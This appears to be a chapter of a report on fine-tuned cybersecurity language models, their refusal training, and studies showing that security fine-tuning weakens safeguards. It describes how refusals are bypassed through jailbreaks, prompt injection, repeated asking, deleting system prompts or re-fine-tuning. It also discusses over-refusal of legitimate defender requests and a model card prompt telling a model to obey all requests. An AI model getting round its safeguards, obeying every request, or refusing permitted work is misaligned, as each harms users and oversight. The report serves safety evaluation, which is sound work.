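People can also modify open weights to add refusals. In *Llama-Quantara-Sentinel-8B*, an independent developer known as skyuu72 fine-tuned Cisco's chat model to help only defenders. The training took 122 minutes on one graphics processor, and the whole project cost less than $200.

Sentinel's training set contains 12,586 examples, of which 1,419 teach the model when to refuse. skyuu72 paired every request the model should refuse with a related defensive request it should answer in full. For instance, the model learns to decline to write a tool that tries stolen passwords on many websites, but to explain how to detect one. This pairing addresses the kind of over-refusal that Campbell and colleagues found in the student competition.

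The developer also found a workable rule for phishing. Sentinel will write a fake phishing message if the user says it is for a company's awareness campaign, but it declines to build the web page that captures the victim's password. Cisco's list of excluded uses would rule out the message.

To test Sentinel, skyuu72 wrote 46 requests for attack tools or instructions and 46 requests that a defender might reasonably make. Another language model judged whether each answer to an attack request contained material that someone could use in an attack. It found such material in four answers from Cisco's model and none from Sentinel. The four answers included a working program that encrypts documents and a script that erases records of an intruder's logins.

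Sentinel leaked on none of the 46 test requests, but it could still leak quite a few times in normal use. A model that leaked on 2% of attack requests would pass this test about four times in ten, and one that leaked on 6% would pass about once in twenty. These calculations assume that the 46 requests resemble what attackers would ask. The developer wrote them and also chose the subjects of the training data, so they are probably easier for Sentinel than a stranger's requests would be.

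The comparison with Cisco's model is weak for a similar reason. Only four requests separated the two models, and if both were equally safe, all four would favor the same model one time in eight by chance. The evidence that Sentinel refuses more often is stronger. A search for typical refusal phrases found them in all 46 of Sentinel's answers but only 33 of the answers from Cisco's model, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. The judge found only four leaks among the other 13 answers from Cisco's model because some were vague or harmless.

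Two features of the method also favor Sentinel. The developer made six training runs and required zero leaks before releasing a model, so the published zero is partly a result of selection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote the training examples and judged the answers, so if it misclassifies some kind of dangerous answer as safe, the error could affect both the training and the test. The developer did check the judge against hand-labeled examples.

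In other ways this is the most careful safety test that any of these builders has published. It covers the compressed file that most people will download, and skyuu72 released the requests, answers and testing code. The developer also repeated the attack requests without the system prompt. Sentinel refused all 46 again, which is good evidence that its refusals do not depend on the prompt. But this does not show how it would respond to different requests. The tests also cover only English and single questions, although an attacker who receives a refusal will usually try again.

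Sentinel's model card says a user cannot simply remove the model's refusals "on the way past". That is fair if the user only deletes the system prompt, but not if they are willing to fine-tune the model again. Doing so may take no longer than the developer's own fine-tuning did.

The additional training had drawbacks. Sentinel raised an alarm on 27.3% of harmless log entries, well above the developer's own limit of 15%. Its accuracy at matching descriptions of vulnerabilities to the type of programming error behind them was 67.6%, down from 71.0% for Cisco's model. A defender might accept these drawbacks in exchange for a safer model, but an attacker has no reason to and can download Cisco's original instead. Hugging Face counted 44 downloads of Sentinel in a month, compared with more than 11,000 for Cisco's chat model.

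### Builders who say little

Trend Micro's model card for Primus (Yu et al.) has no statement on misuse, but it includes safety results. It compares Primus with Meta's original model on tests from Garak, a free tool that looks for unsafe behavior in language models. On the malware-generation tests, Meta's model scores 14.34% and Primus scores 29.00%. Trend Micro doesn't specify in the card whether a higher score is better. It probably is, because Meta's model scores 90% on a test of toxic writing, and a respected assistant is unlikely to fail such a test 90% of the time. If so, Primus behaved safely in more of the malware tests than Meta's model but still failed most of them.

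The 496 security examples that Yu and colleagues at Trend Micro used for fine-tuning cover defensive tasks such as explaining alerts, analyzing suspicious commands and fixing insecure settings. None of the listed tasks involves writing an exploit.

The much larger collection for continued pretraining, which includes the material from underground forums, is less restricted. The filters that Yu and colleagues describe remove duplicates, badly written text and web-page clutter, but not dangerous material. Yu and colleagues also switched off a standard rule that discards any page containing curly brackets, which are common in code. This is sensible for a security model, and it probably keeps some attack code in the data.

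The model card for segolilylabs' *Lily-Cybersecurity-7B-v0.2* reports no safety test. The model's training subjects include hacking and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. In the card's sample answer, the model explains how a fake Wi-Fi access point works and then how to guard against one. The builder's only guidance on misuse is "Stay within the law and use ethically," but the system prompt tells the model to obey all requests. According to segolilylabs, the license is Apache-2.0, without the extra restrictions that Kindo adds.

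RedSage is a newer model from universities in Abu Dhabi, Bonn and Milan. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, on 11.7 billion tokens of web text. They added a smaller set of hand-picked sources, including accounts of successful break-ins from penetration-testing exercises, guides to hacking techniques and examples of the code that attackers send to vulnerable programs.

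They then used language models to turn this collection into 266,180 conversations between an expert and an assistant. One model planned which skills a document could teach, and another wrote the conversations. About 39,000 of the conversations teach offensive skills, and another 10,500 cover the tools in Kali, a version of Linux made for penetration testers. The software checked the conversations for format, consistency and relevance to the topic.

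Training on these conversations rewards detailed help with attacks, so any refusals in the finished model probably come from other training data. Suryanto and colleagues mixed in general-purpose instructions from another project and finished with preference training on a public dataset. Either source could contain refusals. Their main tests measure security knowledge, skill with tools and general ability.

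Suryanto and colleagues also published the training data for their model, RedSage, as Trend Micro did for its own. Anyone can therefore look up what RedSage learned about attacks, or reuse its offensive conversations in another model. Suryanto and colleagues report that Cisco, Kindo and segolilylabs keep their training data closed, so outsiders cannot look up the same about Kindo's Deep Hat.

The table brings together what each builder has published. The Deep Hat row describes the open V1 model.

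| Model | Starting model | Offensive material in training | Stated policy on refusals | Published safety test | License limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec chat model | Llama 3.1-8B (base) | Web text with extra weight on attackers' methods | Refuse malware and phishing; add a guard model | HarmBench, with and without Llama Guard | Meta's Llama terms |
| Deep Hat V1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | More than a million security question-and-answer pairs, including malware | "Uncensored" for red and blue teams | None on its card | Apache-2.0 plus eleven restrictions, none specific to hacking |
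| Whitehat | Qwen3.8-27B | Requests for exploits, malware and evasion, with helpful answers | Answer all security requests; refuse physical harm and child abuse material | 61 of the builder's own requests, plus a few with images and in other languages | Apache-2.0 plus terms requiring permission to test a system |
| Sentinel | Foundation-Sec chat model | Attack requests paired with refusals | Help defenders only | 92 of the builder's own requests, half of them for attacks | Meta's Llama terms |
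| Primus | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Security text, including notes from underground forums | None on its card | Garak and a test of over-refusal | MIT license plus Meta's Llama terms |
| Lily | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 22,000 pairs on security and hacking | "You obey all requests" in the prompt | None on its card | Apache-2.0 |
| RedSage | Qwen3-8B-Base | About 39,000 conversations on offensive skills, plus hacking guides | Training aims at detailed help, including with attacks | Main tests measure ability | Model, data and code are public |

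## Does security fine-tuning remove the safety training a model started with?

Security fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals, but only if the model had learned to refuse. A base model has little or no safety training to lose, so if a model built on one writes ransomware on request, it makes more sense to ask whether the developer added safety training. When a developer starts from an instruction-tuned model, anyone can check whether refusals weakened by sending the same harmful requests to the original and the new version and comparing the answers.

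### Which released models had safety training to lose

Cisco's models and RedSage were built from base models. According to fdtn-ai, Cisco's chat and reasoning models both extend Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B*, the first model in the family. Any refusals trained into either are therefore Cisco's work, not Meta's.

Deep Hat V1 probably belongs in the same group, but its Hugging Face card is ambiguous. The card names the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, yet lists "Pretraining & Post-training" among the inherited features. Post-training is the usual name for the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse requests. If Kindo started from a post-trained model, that model had some refusals that fine-tuning could remove.

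Primus, Lily, Whitehat and Sentinel all started from models already trained to answer requests. Yu and colleagues write in the Primus model card that they used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B, although a panel on the same Hugging Face page lists the base version.

Whitehat's and Sentinel's developers deliberately trained them on refusals, so we can learn little from them about accidental damage. Lily's model card includes no safety test. Of these models, only Primus has published safety scores from before and after ordinary security training. The best-known evidence of damage comes from models that researchers trained for an experiment.

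### The CyberLLMInstruct study

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), of the University of Kent, ran that experiment in *CyberLLMInstruct*. They collected 54,928 pairs of requests and answers, drawing on hacking competitions, academic papers, industry reports and public lists of vulnerabilities, and fine-tuned seven open-weight models on them. The pairs cover subjects such as malware analysis, phishing simulations and zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix.

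According to a follow-up study, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), 35% of the data covers malware and 25% covers phishing and other social engineering. The rest covers subjects such as password attacks and flooding a website with traffic. The researchers call the material "pseudo-malicious" because it describes attacks step by step, sometimes in pseudo-code, but contains no working harmful code.

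Safety-trained models treat much of the material in CyberLLMInstruct as harmful. When the researchers asked several commercial models to reword its instruction-response pairs, many consistently refused. Fine-tuning on the dataset therefore trains a model to answer the kind of request that its safety training probably taught it to refuse.

The researchers trained each model for ten full passes over the data, then sent it 275 generated attacks. Another language model scored the responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Scores fell for all seven models and every type of attack. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions a model is supposed to follow, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

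The same training improved the models' security knowledge, with a best score of 92.50% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test. For comparison, Yu and colleagues measured 85.6% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on a 500-question version of that test, before any security training. The fine-tuned models clearly still worked, but the CyberMetric result does not rule out wider damage, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write worse long answers than before.

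A fall from 0.95 to 0.15 is too large to dismiss as noise, but how to interpret it is less certain, because that depends on how the judge scored answers about attacks. A model fine-tuned on attack descriptions may bring up attacks when nobody asks for them, and a judge could mark such an answer as unsafe even though the model had not failed to refuse a harmful request.

### The same data under a different test

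In the follow-up study, ElZemity and colleagues replaced this judge with Garak, the testing tool that Trend Micro also used. They trained four models on the same pairs for three epochs and ran 14,395 tests on each. They sorted the tests into seven of the ten categories in a list of risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The table shows the percentage of tests each model failed before and after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

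| Category | What some of the tests involve | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | DeepSeek R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Dropping the rules; obeying instructions hidden in text | 9.1 → 68.7 | 8.6 → 63.2 | 7.8 → 71.4 | 9.5 → 72.0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Completing passages from novels and news articles | 16.7 → 58.9 | 15.4 → 55.6 | 18.2 → 62.1 | 19.0 → 63.0 |
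| Data and model poisoning | Writing malware; responding to toxic text | 12.4 → 71.8 | 11.8 → 69.5 | 13.6 → 74.2 | 14.0 → 75.0 |
| Improper output handling | Helping with malicious acts; using slurs | 8.9 → 50.1 | 8.4 → 48.5 | 9.7 → 52.3 | 10.0 → 53.0 |
| Excessive agency | Producing code that attacks a database or web template | 14.2 → 63.6 | 12.8 → 61.8 | 15.1 → 65.4 | 15.5 → 66.0 |
| Embedding weaknesses | Repeating a word endlessly; identifying prime numbers | 21.1 → 64.5 | 20.0 → 61.9 | 22.3 → 67.2 | 22.8 → 68.0 |
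| Misinformation | Agreeing with false claims; inventing software packages | 16.0 → 74.6 | 14.9 → 72.9 | 17.2 → 76.8 | 17.6 → 77.5 |

Failure rates rose in all 28 comparisons, by about 40 to 64 percentage points. Prompt injection was the worst category according to the study's text, which gives a rate of 77.5% for DeepSeek R1 8B, but the study's table lists that figure under misinformation.

ElZemity and colleagues describe this as independent validation of CyberLLMInstruct. The testing tool was new, which makes it less likely that the first result came from a quirk of the first judge. But the same three people trained the models on the same data, and three of the four models were also in the first study. If the damage came from something unusual in the data or the training settings, both studies would show it. No outside group appears to have repeated either study.

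After fine-tuning, the four models also rank in the same order in every category and are never more than nine points apart. This regularity is surprising because the models came from different companies with their own approaches to safety training, and the tests range from malware to prime numbers. An outside team could check whether the scores are really this consistent across such different tests.

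It isn't fully clear whether the Kent models started as base models or instruction-tuned ones. The researchers call the starting versions "original pre-trained models without fine-tuning", which would normally mean base models. But they also write that these versions often gave "quick rejection responses" to harmful requests, which suggests instruction tuning. The difference matters because a base model can pass a prompt-injection test by ignoring the instruction, then fail the same test once fine-tuning has taught it to follow instructions. If the Kent models started as base models, the rise in failures would partly reflect this new ability to follow instructions.

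### How much of the damage concerns refusals

Many of the Garak tests have nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. Some check whether a model wrongly calls a number prime, recommends a software package that doesn't exist, or completes a page of a novel from memory. The categories for misinformation, embedding weaknesses and sensitive information contain 5,460 of the 14,395 tests, or 38%, and few of those tests call for a refusal.

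The prompt-injection category includes several kinds of test. Some use a "DAN" prompt, a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without rules. Others hide text in a simple code and check whether the model decodes it. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another. On Trend Micro's card, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B scores 29% on the DAN tests and 100% on the encoding tests. ElZemity and colleagues combine both kinds into one failure rate, so readers can't tell how much of Mistral 7B's rise from 9.1% to 68.7% came from jailbreaks.

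The most relevant tests are in two categories whose names don't make their contents obvious. "Data and model poisoning" includes requests for malware, and "improper output handling" includes requests for help with malicious acts. Failures in both categories rose steeply in all four models. However, the published table combines the malware requests with tests of toxic language, and the malicious-act requests with tests of swearing and slurs.

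All four models took longer to complete the tests afterwards, a further hint that fine-tuning weakened their safety training. Mistral 7B's time rose from 69 minutes to 112. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the fine-tuned models giving detailed answers to requests that the originals had quickly refused. That is plausible, but a model trained on long answers will also write longer responses to requests the original would have answered.

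The fine-tuned models very probably refused less often. But they also seem to have become less reliable at things that safety training barely affects, and the percentages in the table do not measure how much less often they refused.

### Was the security content to blame?

Both Kent studies compare models before and after fine-tuning on security data. This comparison cannot show whether the security content weakened the safety training, because fine-tuning on any data might have weakened it somewhat. Separating the two effects would require a second copy of each model, trained for just as long on the same number of harmless pairs. A third copy, trained only on defensive material, would show whether descriptions of attacks weaken safety training more than security text in general does.

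Neither study has such a control. ElZemity and colleagues list experiments with different kinds and amounts of security data as future work.

Research in other fields shows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and code. Attacks succeeded more often after this training, and more often still when harmful examples were mixed in. Cisco found that versions of Llama-2-7B that Microsoft had adapted for biomedicine, finance and law were over 22 times more likely to give a harmful response than the original, which must therefore have given one in less than 5% of the tests.

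The format of the training data may matter as well as its subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research which found that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most. Step-by-step descriptions of attacks are often written as lists, as are instructions for removing malware or securing a server.

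Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety if they resemble harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened with harmless examples chosen because the model represented them internally in much the same way as harmful data, or because they changed its weights in a similar direction. Defensive security text could plausibly have the same effect, because an explanation of how to detect ransomware has a lot in common with an explanation of how to build it. Whether the two are similar enough to weaken safety has to be measured.

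The content of the training data does seem to have an effect of its own. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studies models that began to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. It compares examples of insecure code with closely matched examples of secure code. For each example, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights, and compares it with the gradients of the harmful outputs. Given one insecure and one secure example, this method could identify the insecure one up to 86.5% of the time, so similar-looking code pushed the model in different directions depending on whether it was secure.

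The insecure-code result supports the idea that attack examples could damage safety training more than defensive ones, but it does not show that they do, because insecure code differs from an attack guide. A model trained to write flawed programs for people who asked for sound ones learns to harm its users, while an exploit in a penetration-testing course gives the student what they asked for.

When ElZemity and colleagues added warnings and legal context to the same training pairs, the fine-tuned models had lower failure rates than the original models in six of the seven categories. This is the nearest thing to a control. If the rewording left the technical content intact, as the researchers intended, that content alone can't explain the damage, and the way an answer presents an attack seems to matter too.

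*DataRx* (2026), however, cites earlier research suggesting that well-meaning users who train a model for a specific task are unlikely to make it harmful by accident. This is more plausible for a model trained to sort alerts into categories than for one trained to answer any question about hacking.

### How released models compare

The Kent models were trained on far more attack material, in the form of answered requests, than Primus was. The table gives a rough measure of how much training each model had, calculated as the number of training pairs multiplied by the number of passes over the data.

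| Training | Pairs | Passes | Pairs seen in total | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberLLMInstruct study | 54,928 | 10 | About 549,000 | Descriptions of attacks |
| Garak study | 54,928 | 3 | About 165,000 | Descriptions of attacks |
| Lily | 22,000 | 5 | 110,000 | Security and hacking |
| Primus | 835 | 2 | 1,670 | Defensive tasks and general conversation |

The table leaves out Primus's continued pretraining, which gave the model little practice in answering requests.

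Yu and colleagues ran Garak on the finished model and reported "no significant differences" from Meta's original, which is a generous summary of the scores on their model card. The DAN jailbreak score rose from 29.0% to 41.7%, and the malware score roughly doubled, as described earlier. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers safe requests that sound dangerous, fell from 93.2% to 83.2%.

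If higher scores are better, as seems likely, all three changes suggest that Primus refuses more than Meta's model does, because it resists more jailbreaks, writes malware less often and refuses more harmless requests. If lower scores are better, all three suggest that it refuses less. None of the three scores changed by more than 15 points, whereas failures on prompt injection rose by 55 to 64 points in the Garak study.

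The two sets of scores come from different selections of tests and different versions of Llama, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, Primus shows that a builder can give a model security training without a collapse like the one the Kent researchers found. It isn't clear which part of the process protected Primus. The small number of examples, their defensive subjects, the general conversations and the final merge with Meta's original model could each have helped. Yu and colleagues published Garak scores only for the merged model, so the security training may have weakened the refusals before the merge restored them.

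Lily is much closer to the Kent models. Over five epochs, segolilylabs gave it about two-thirds as much training as the models in the Garak study had. Of the released models that had safety training to lose, Lily may be the most likely to have lost some by accident. No published test shows whether it did, and Lily's instruction to obey all requests would make a loss hard to notice in ordinary use.

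The best recent evidence on deliberately offensive training is Whitehat, which answered Quadux's offensive security requests but still refused those about physical harm and child abuse material. Its training data included refusals on those subjects, so the result doesn't show what would have happened without them. But a model can evidently lose its refusals in one field and keep them in another, so learning about attacks doesn't have to cause the broad damage seen in the Kent studies.

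Fine-tuning may also leave some of the original safety training in place. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, describes earlier evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally while answering it. In such a model, fine-tuning has broken the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it.

### Defensive data and attack examples

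Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on purely defensive data risks weakening its refusals, since even fine-tuning on mathematics problems can do so. Primus suggests that the effect can be modest when the data set is small and the builder takes steps to restore the original behavior. That result may not carry over to a defensive data set of 50,000 pairs. If every request in it gets a full answer, the training data contains 50,000 examples of compliance and no refusals.

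Fine-tuning on attack examples almost certainly removes some of the safety training, because a model that learns to answer some requests for exploits will answer others. For a red-team model, that is the purpose of the fine-tuning. It is harder to predict how far the loss spreads to other subjects, but Whitehat suggests that including refusals on those subjects in the training data can limit it.

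A small number of attack examples may be enough to weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* mentions researchers who removed GPT-4's safety guardrails with 340 adversarial examples, which would be 0.6% of a data set as large as CyberLLMInstruct. Mixing the examples with tens of thousands of defensive ones might dilute the effect. But a developer who collects security text from the web could easily include that many attack guides by accident, so even a data set labeled defensive should be checked for them.

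A base model has no refusals for either kind of fine-tuning data to remove. A builder who starts from one and wants it to refuse some requests has to add that behavior.

Whatever model they started from, builders can measure refusals directly by sending the tuned model a set of clearly harmful requests and a set of similar but legitimate ones, and counting how many of each it refuses. If the starting model was instruction-tuned, running both sets on it as well takes little extra work and shows how much the fine-tuning changed the refusal rates.

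## Do a security model's refusals sit in its weights, its system prompt or a filter?

Cisco's reasoning model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, refuses some harmful requests from its weights alone. It refuses far more with Cisco's system prompt, and Llama Guard blocks most of the harmful answers that remain. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, tested the model on HarmBench without the system prompt, with it, and with both the system prompt and Llama Guard.

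### What HarmBench measures

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a public test set that includes 400 text requests most people would want a public model to refuse. Of these, 200 stand alone, 100 come with background material, such as a profile of the person the user wants to deceive, and 100 ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. The subjects include chemical weapons, harassment and election lies.

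Only 67 of the 400 requests concern cybercrime, according to the counts in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026). A model that helped with all 67 and refused everything else would still score 83.25%.

A model passes a HarmBench test if it refuses the request or answers without doing the harmful thing, and fails if it clearly tries to comply. A keylogger counts as a failure even if its code has errors, and a harmful answer still fails if it includes a warning. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill, so a failure does not mean that an attacker received anything useful.

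They also removed requests that many people might make for good reasons. For example, developers need encryption code for security software, and criminals need it for ransomware. Removing such requests makes sense in a test that treats every refusal as correct, but it leaves out the dual-use questions that take up much of a defender's day, such as how malware survives a restart.

HarmBench's creators used it to compare 18 ways of getting harmful answers out of models, most of them more elaborate than simply asking. Neither of Cisco's reports names any such method, and Weerawardhena and colleagues describe their run as a test of "simple toxicity". Cisco's scores therefore probably show how often a model refuses a plain request made once. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a leaderboard that also sends the requests directly, and lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer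 separates the best models well.

### What each layer adds

The table shows the January 2026 results, with the percentages converted into numbers of requests. The chat model is Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct.

| Model and setup | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's reasoning model, no system prompt | 217 | 183 | 54.25% |
| Cisco's reasoning model, with system prompt | 372 | 28 | 93.00% |
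| Cisco's reasoning model, with system prompt and Llama Guard | 393 | 7 | 98.25% |
| Cisco's chat model, with its default system prompt | 380 | 20 | 95.00% |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 251 | 149 | 62.75% |

The system prompt added 155 passes and Llama Guard another 21. The guard's contribution looks small partly because Cisco added it last, when only 28 failures remained. It removed three-quarters of those. Cisco doesn't report a run with the guard but no prompt. If the guard also caught three-quarters of the 183 failures in the first row, the pass rate would be about 89%. That is a rough guess, because the answers that get past a prompt may be unusually easy or hard for a guard to recognize.

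Anyone can raise the downloaded model's failures from seven to 183, with no training, by running it without the prompt or the guard. This can also happen by accident if a company replaces the built-in prompt with its own instructions, for example to make the model write reports in a house style. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the safety instructions when customizing the prompt, and a customer who overlooks this may end up with something close to the 54.25% version.

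The chat model's 95% figure doesn't show how many of its refusals come from its weights, because Cisco doesn't report testing the model without a system prompt.

Without its system prompt, the reasoning model passed 34 fewer requests than Meta's Llama. This suggests that Cisco put less refusal training into the weights than Meta did. It is not evidence that security training removed Meta's safety training, because Cisco started from Llama's base version.

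Even that conclusion is tentative, because Yang and colleagues state whether each Cisco model had a system prompt but not whether Llama had one. The comparison with the first row is fair if Llama ran without a prompt; otherwise, the prompt may account for some of its lead. Llama's score is also a poor baseline for the 93% and 95% results unless it ran with a similar prompt, since Llama might do just as well with Cisco's instructions.

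### The rule against other subjects

Cisco's prompt for the reasoning model has instructions to refuse harmful requests and any question "not directly related to cybersecurity", however harmless. The chat model's default prompt has the same rule on off-topic questions.

A rule against answering off-topic requests could account for most of a model's refusals on HarmBench. The model could pass all 333 requests outside the cybercrime category without recognizing any harm, because it would refuse them as off topic, just as it would refuse a request for a soup recipe.

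The overall scores are therefore a weak measure of how the models handle hacking requests. With the prompt, the reasoning model failed 28 requests. Depending on how many of those concerned cybercrime, it passed between 39 (58%) and all 67 of the cybercrime requests. For the chat model, the same calculation gives a range of 70% to 100%. These ranges assume that Cisco used the standard 400 requests, as the total suggests.

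A model can comply with considerably fewer harmful requests overall while its compliance with cybercrime requests hardly changes. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compares versions of Mistral-Large on the 300 HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright. One version complied with 35.0% of them and another with 20.7%. Compliance with requests about chemical and biological harm fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, but compliance with cybercrime requests fell only from 43.3% to 35.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

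Cisco's reasoning model won 62.6% of its comparisons with a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, which tests answers to general requests. It could hardly have done so while following the rule to refuse every question outside cybersecurity. Either Cisco left the system prompt out of that test or the model often ignored the rule. If Cisco left it out, the helpfulness and safety scores describe two different setups, and a customer can't get both scores at once.

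Cisco could settle much of this by publishing its HarmBench results by category, or by running the test again with the off-topic rule deleted.

### What Cisco says about safety training

Both technical reports state that Cisco's models had no "dedicated safety alignment procedures beyond basic instruction-tuning", but add that the company followed standard practices to provide a baseline level of alignment. The model cards, which more users are likely to read, include only the second statement. fdtn-ai's card for the chat model says that Cisco followed standard best practices to "align the model with general safety values", although it warns that safe behavior is not guaranteed.

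The two statements can both be true, since ordinary instruction tuning often includes some refusals. The reasoning model's first stage of fine-tuning used about two million examples, including an unstated amount of safety data, which probably explains much of its 54.25% score. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yang and colleagues say this stage covered instruction following, cybersecurity and mathematics, and they don't mention safety.

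They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on 19 tests of ability, but not on HarmBench, so it is unclear whether this stage weakened refusals. It did raise the model's score on one test of instruction following from 71.0% to 83.7%. Following instructions better could help the model obey a system prompt that demands refusals, but it could also make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request when there is no system prompt.

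The card for the reasoning model, also from fdtn-ai, lists a HarmBench score of 93.00% and omits the 54.25%. The published score was measured with the built-in prompt, and a customer who plans to replace that prompt can't tell from the card how much the score depends on it.

### Two scores for the same model

Cisco's 2025 results for two of the same models were noticeably different:

| Model | 2025 | January 2026 |
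|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.43% | 62.75% |
| Cisco's chat model | 91.98% | 95.00% |

Neither of the 2025 percentages matches a whole number of passes out of 400, but they match 289 and 367 passes out of 399, so Cisco may have lost one request. One lost request is far too little to explain the change in Llama's score.

Chance is also unlikely to explain Llama's gap. If each run had used a fresh random sample of about 400 requests, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap is 9.7 points, or 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. The chat model's rise of 3.0 points is 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

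This calculation exaggerates the role of chance, because both runs presumably used the same requests. If so, only randomness in the model's writing and the judge's scoring could change the result. Even if Llama passed or failed half of the 400 requests at random, with even odds, and got the same result on the rest each time, two runs would typically differ by about ten passes. Cisco's differed by 38, so something about the test itself probably changed.

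One possible explanation is how answers to copyright requests are judged. In the original HarmBench, software compares the answer with the protected text, and the model fails only if it reproduces that text. A small model that has not memorized a song passes even if it tries to write out the lyrics, but a language model acting as judge may count the attempt as a failure. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which used such a judge, dropped the copyright requests because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them.

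Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a change of judge could move a score by more than ten points. A change of judge could also explain why only Llama's score fell, because a model that refuses copyright requests as off topic passes under either judging method. But this is a guess, since Cisco doesn't name the judge in either report and Yang and colleagues don't mention copyright when they list the test's subjects.

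Llama's system prompt or maximum answer length may also have changed between the runs. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length could shift results by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. A reasoning model can use that many tokens before it begins its answer. Yang and colleagues don't report their limit.

### How much refusals vary

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a system prompt on 876 harmful requests, 385 of them from HarmBench. The model answered each request 20 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. A language model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

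The label changed at least once for 32% of the requests. Most of these changes were occasional, and a single answer matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Requests about copyright were by far the least stable.

The measured refusal rate also depended on the judge. One judge labeled 83.1% of Llama's answers as refusals, while another labeled 79.3% of the same answers that way. The first judge also labeled 10.9% as partial answers, and counting those as safe would raise the pass rate to 94.0%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Cisco's, because more than half of the requests came from another test.

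An attacker can exploit this variation by asking again. Larsen estimated that, in cases where one of four tested models had complied at least once, an attacker would typically need two tries. HarmBench pass rates based on one answer per request therefore make a model look safer than it is, especially a private copy that nobody monitors.

Fine-tuning adds another source of variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes tests of 150 saved versions of two small open models that researchers had fine-tuned on harmless general-purpose data. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that affects things like the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the resulting models complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests.

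That nine-point range is about as wide as the gap between Cisco's two Llama scores, but a training seed cannot explain that gap, because Cisco tested the same finished Llama model twice. The seed does matter for Cisco's own models, because a second model trained by the same recipe might score several points higher or lower. Similarly, if someone fine-tunes a model once and its score falls by five points, the seed could be the cause rather than the training data.

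Small differences between single HarmBench scores therefore mean little. The reasoning model scored 8.5 points below Llama, a smaller gap than the one between Cisco's two scores for Llama. But the system prompt added 38.75 points, far more than any variation described here, and that difference comes from two runs of one model in the same report.

### Counting wrong refusals as well

A model that refuses every request scores 100% on HarmBench but is useless. A security model also needs a score for how often it refuses legitimate requests, because the easiest way to raise its HarmBench score is to refuse more of everything. Neither of Cisco's reports includes this second score, and Campbell and colleagues counted refusals that defenders received from other models.

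The following counts are invented. Four imaginary models each receive 100 harmful security requests, such as orders for ransomware, and 100 legitimate ones that use similar language, such as questions about how ransomware encrypts files:

| Imaginary model | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses everything | 100 | 100 |
| B: refuses most requests that mention attacks | 95 | 60 |
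| C: usually tells the two kinds apart | 90 | 8 |
| D: answers everything | 0 | 0 |

A is the best model on harmful requests, where B also beats C, and D is the best on legitimate requests. C is the only model that most security teams would want, but readers need both columns to see this.

The difference between B and C grows in ordinary use, because few of a security team's requests are harmful. If a team sends 2,000 requests and 20 are harmful, then at the rates in the table B would refuse 19 of the harmful ones and C would refuse 18. But B would also refuse 1,188 legitimate requests, and C about 158. Staff who met that many refusals from B would soon switch to another model or delete the system prompt, and might lose the useful refusals too.

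The legitimate requests have to be about security. In a general test of over-refusal, a model following Cisco's prompt would lose points for declining to discuss cooking, even though Cisco intends it to decline. Such a test could also miss a model that answers every cooking question but refuses to explain a suspicious script.

Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. Its human evaluators are instructed to count an answer as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. If an analyst asks how to remove a particular piece of malware and the model replies with a paragraph on the importance of strong passwords, it has in effect refused. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss such answers.

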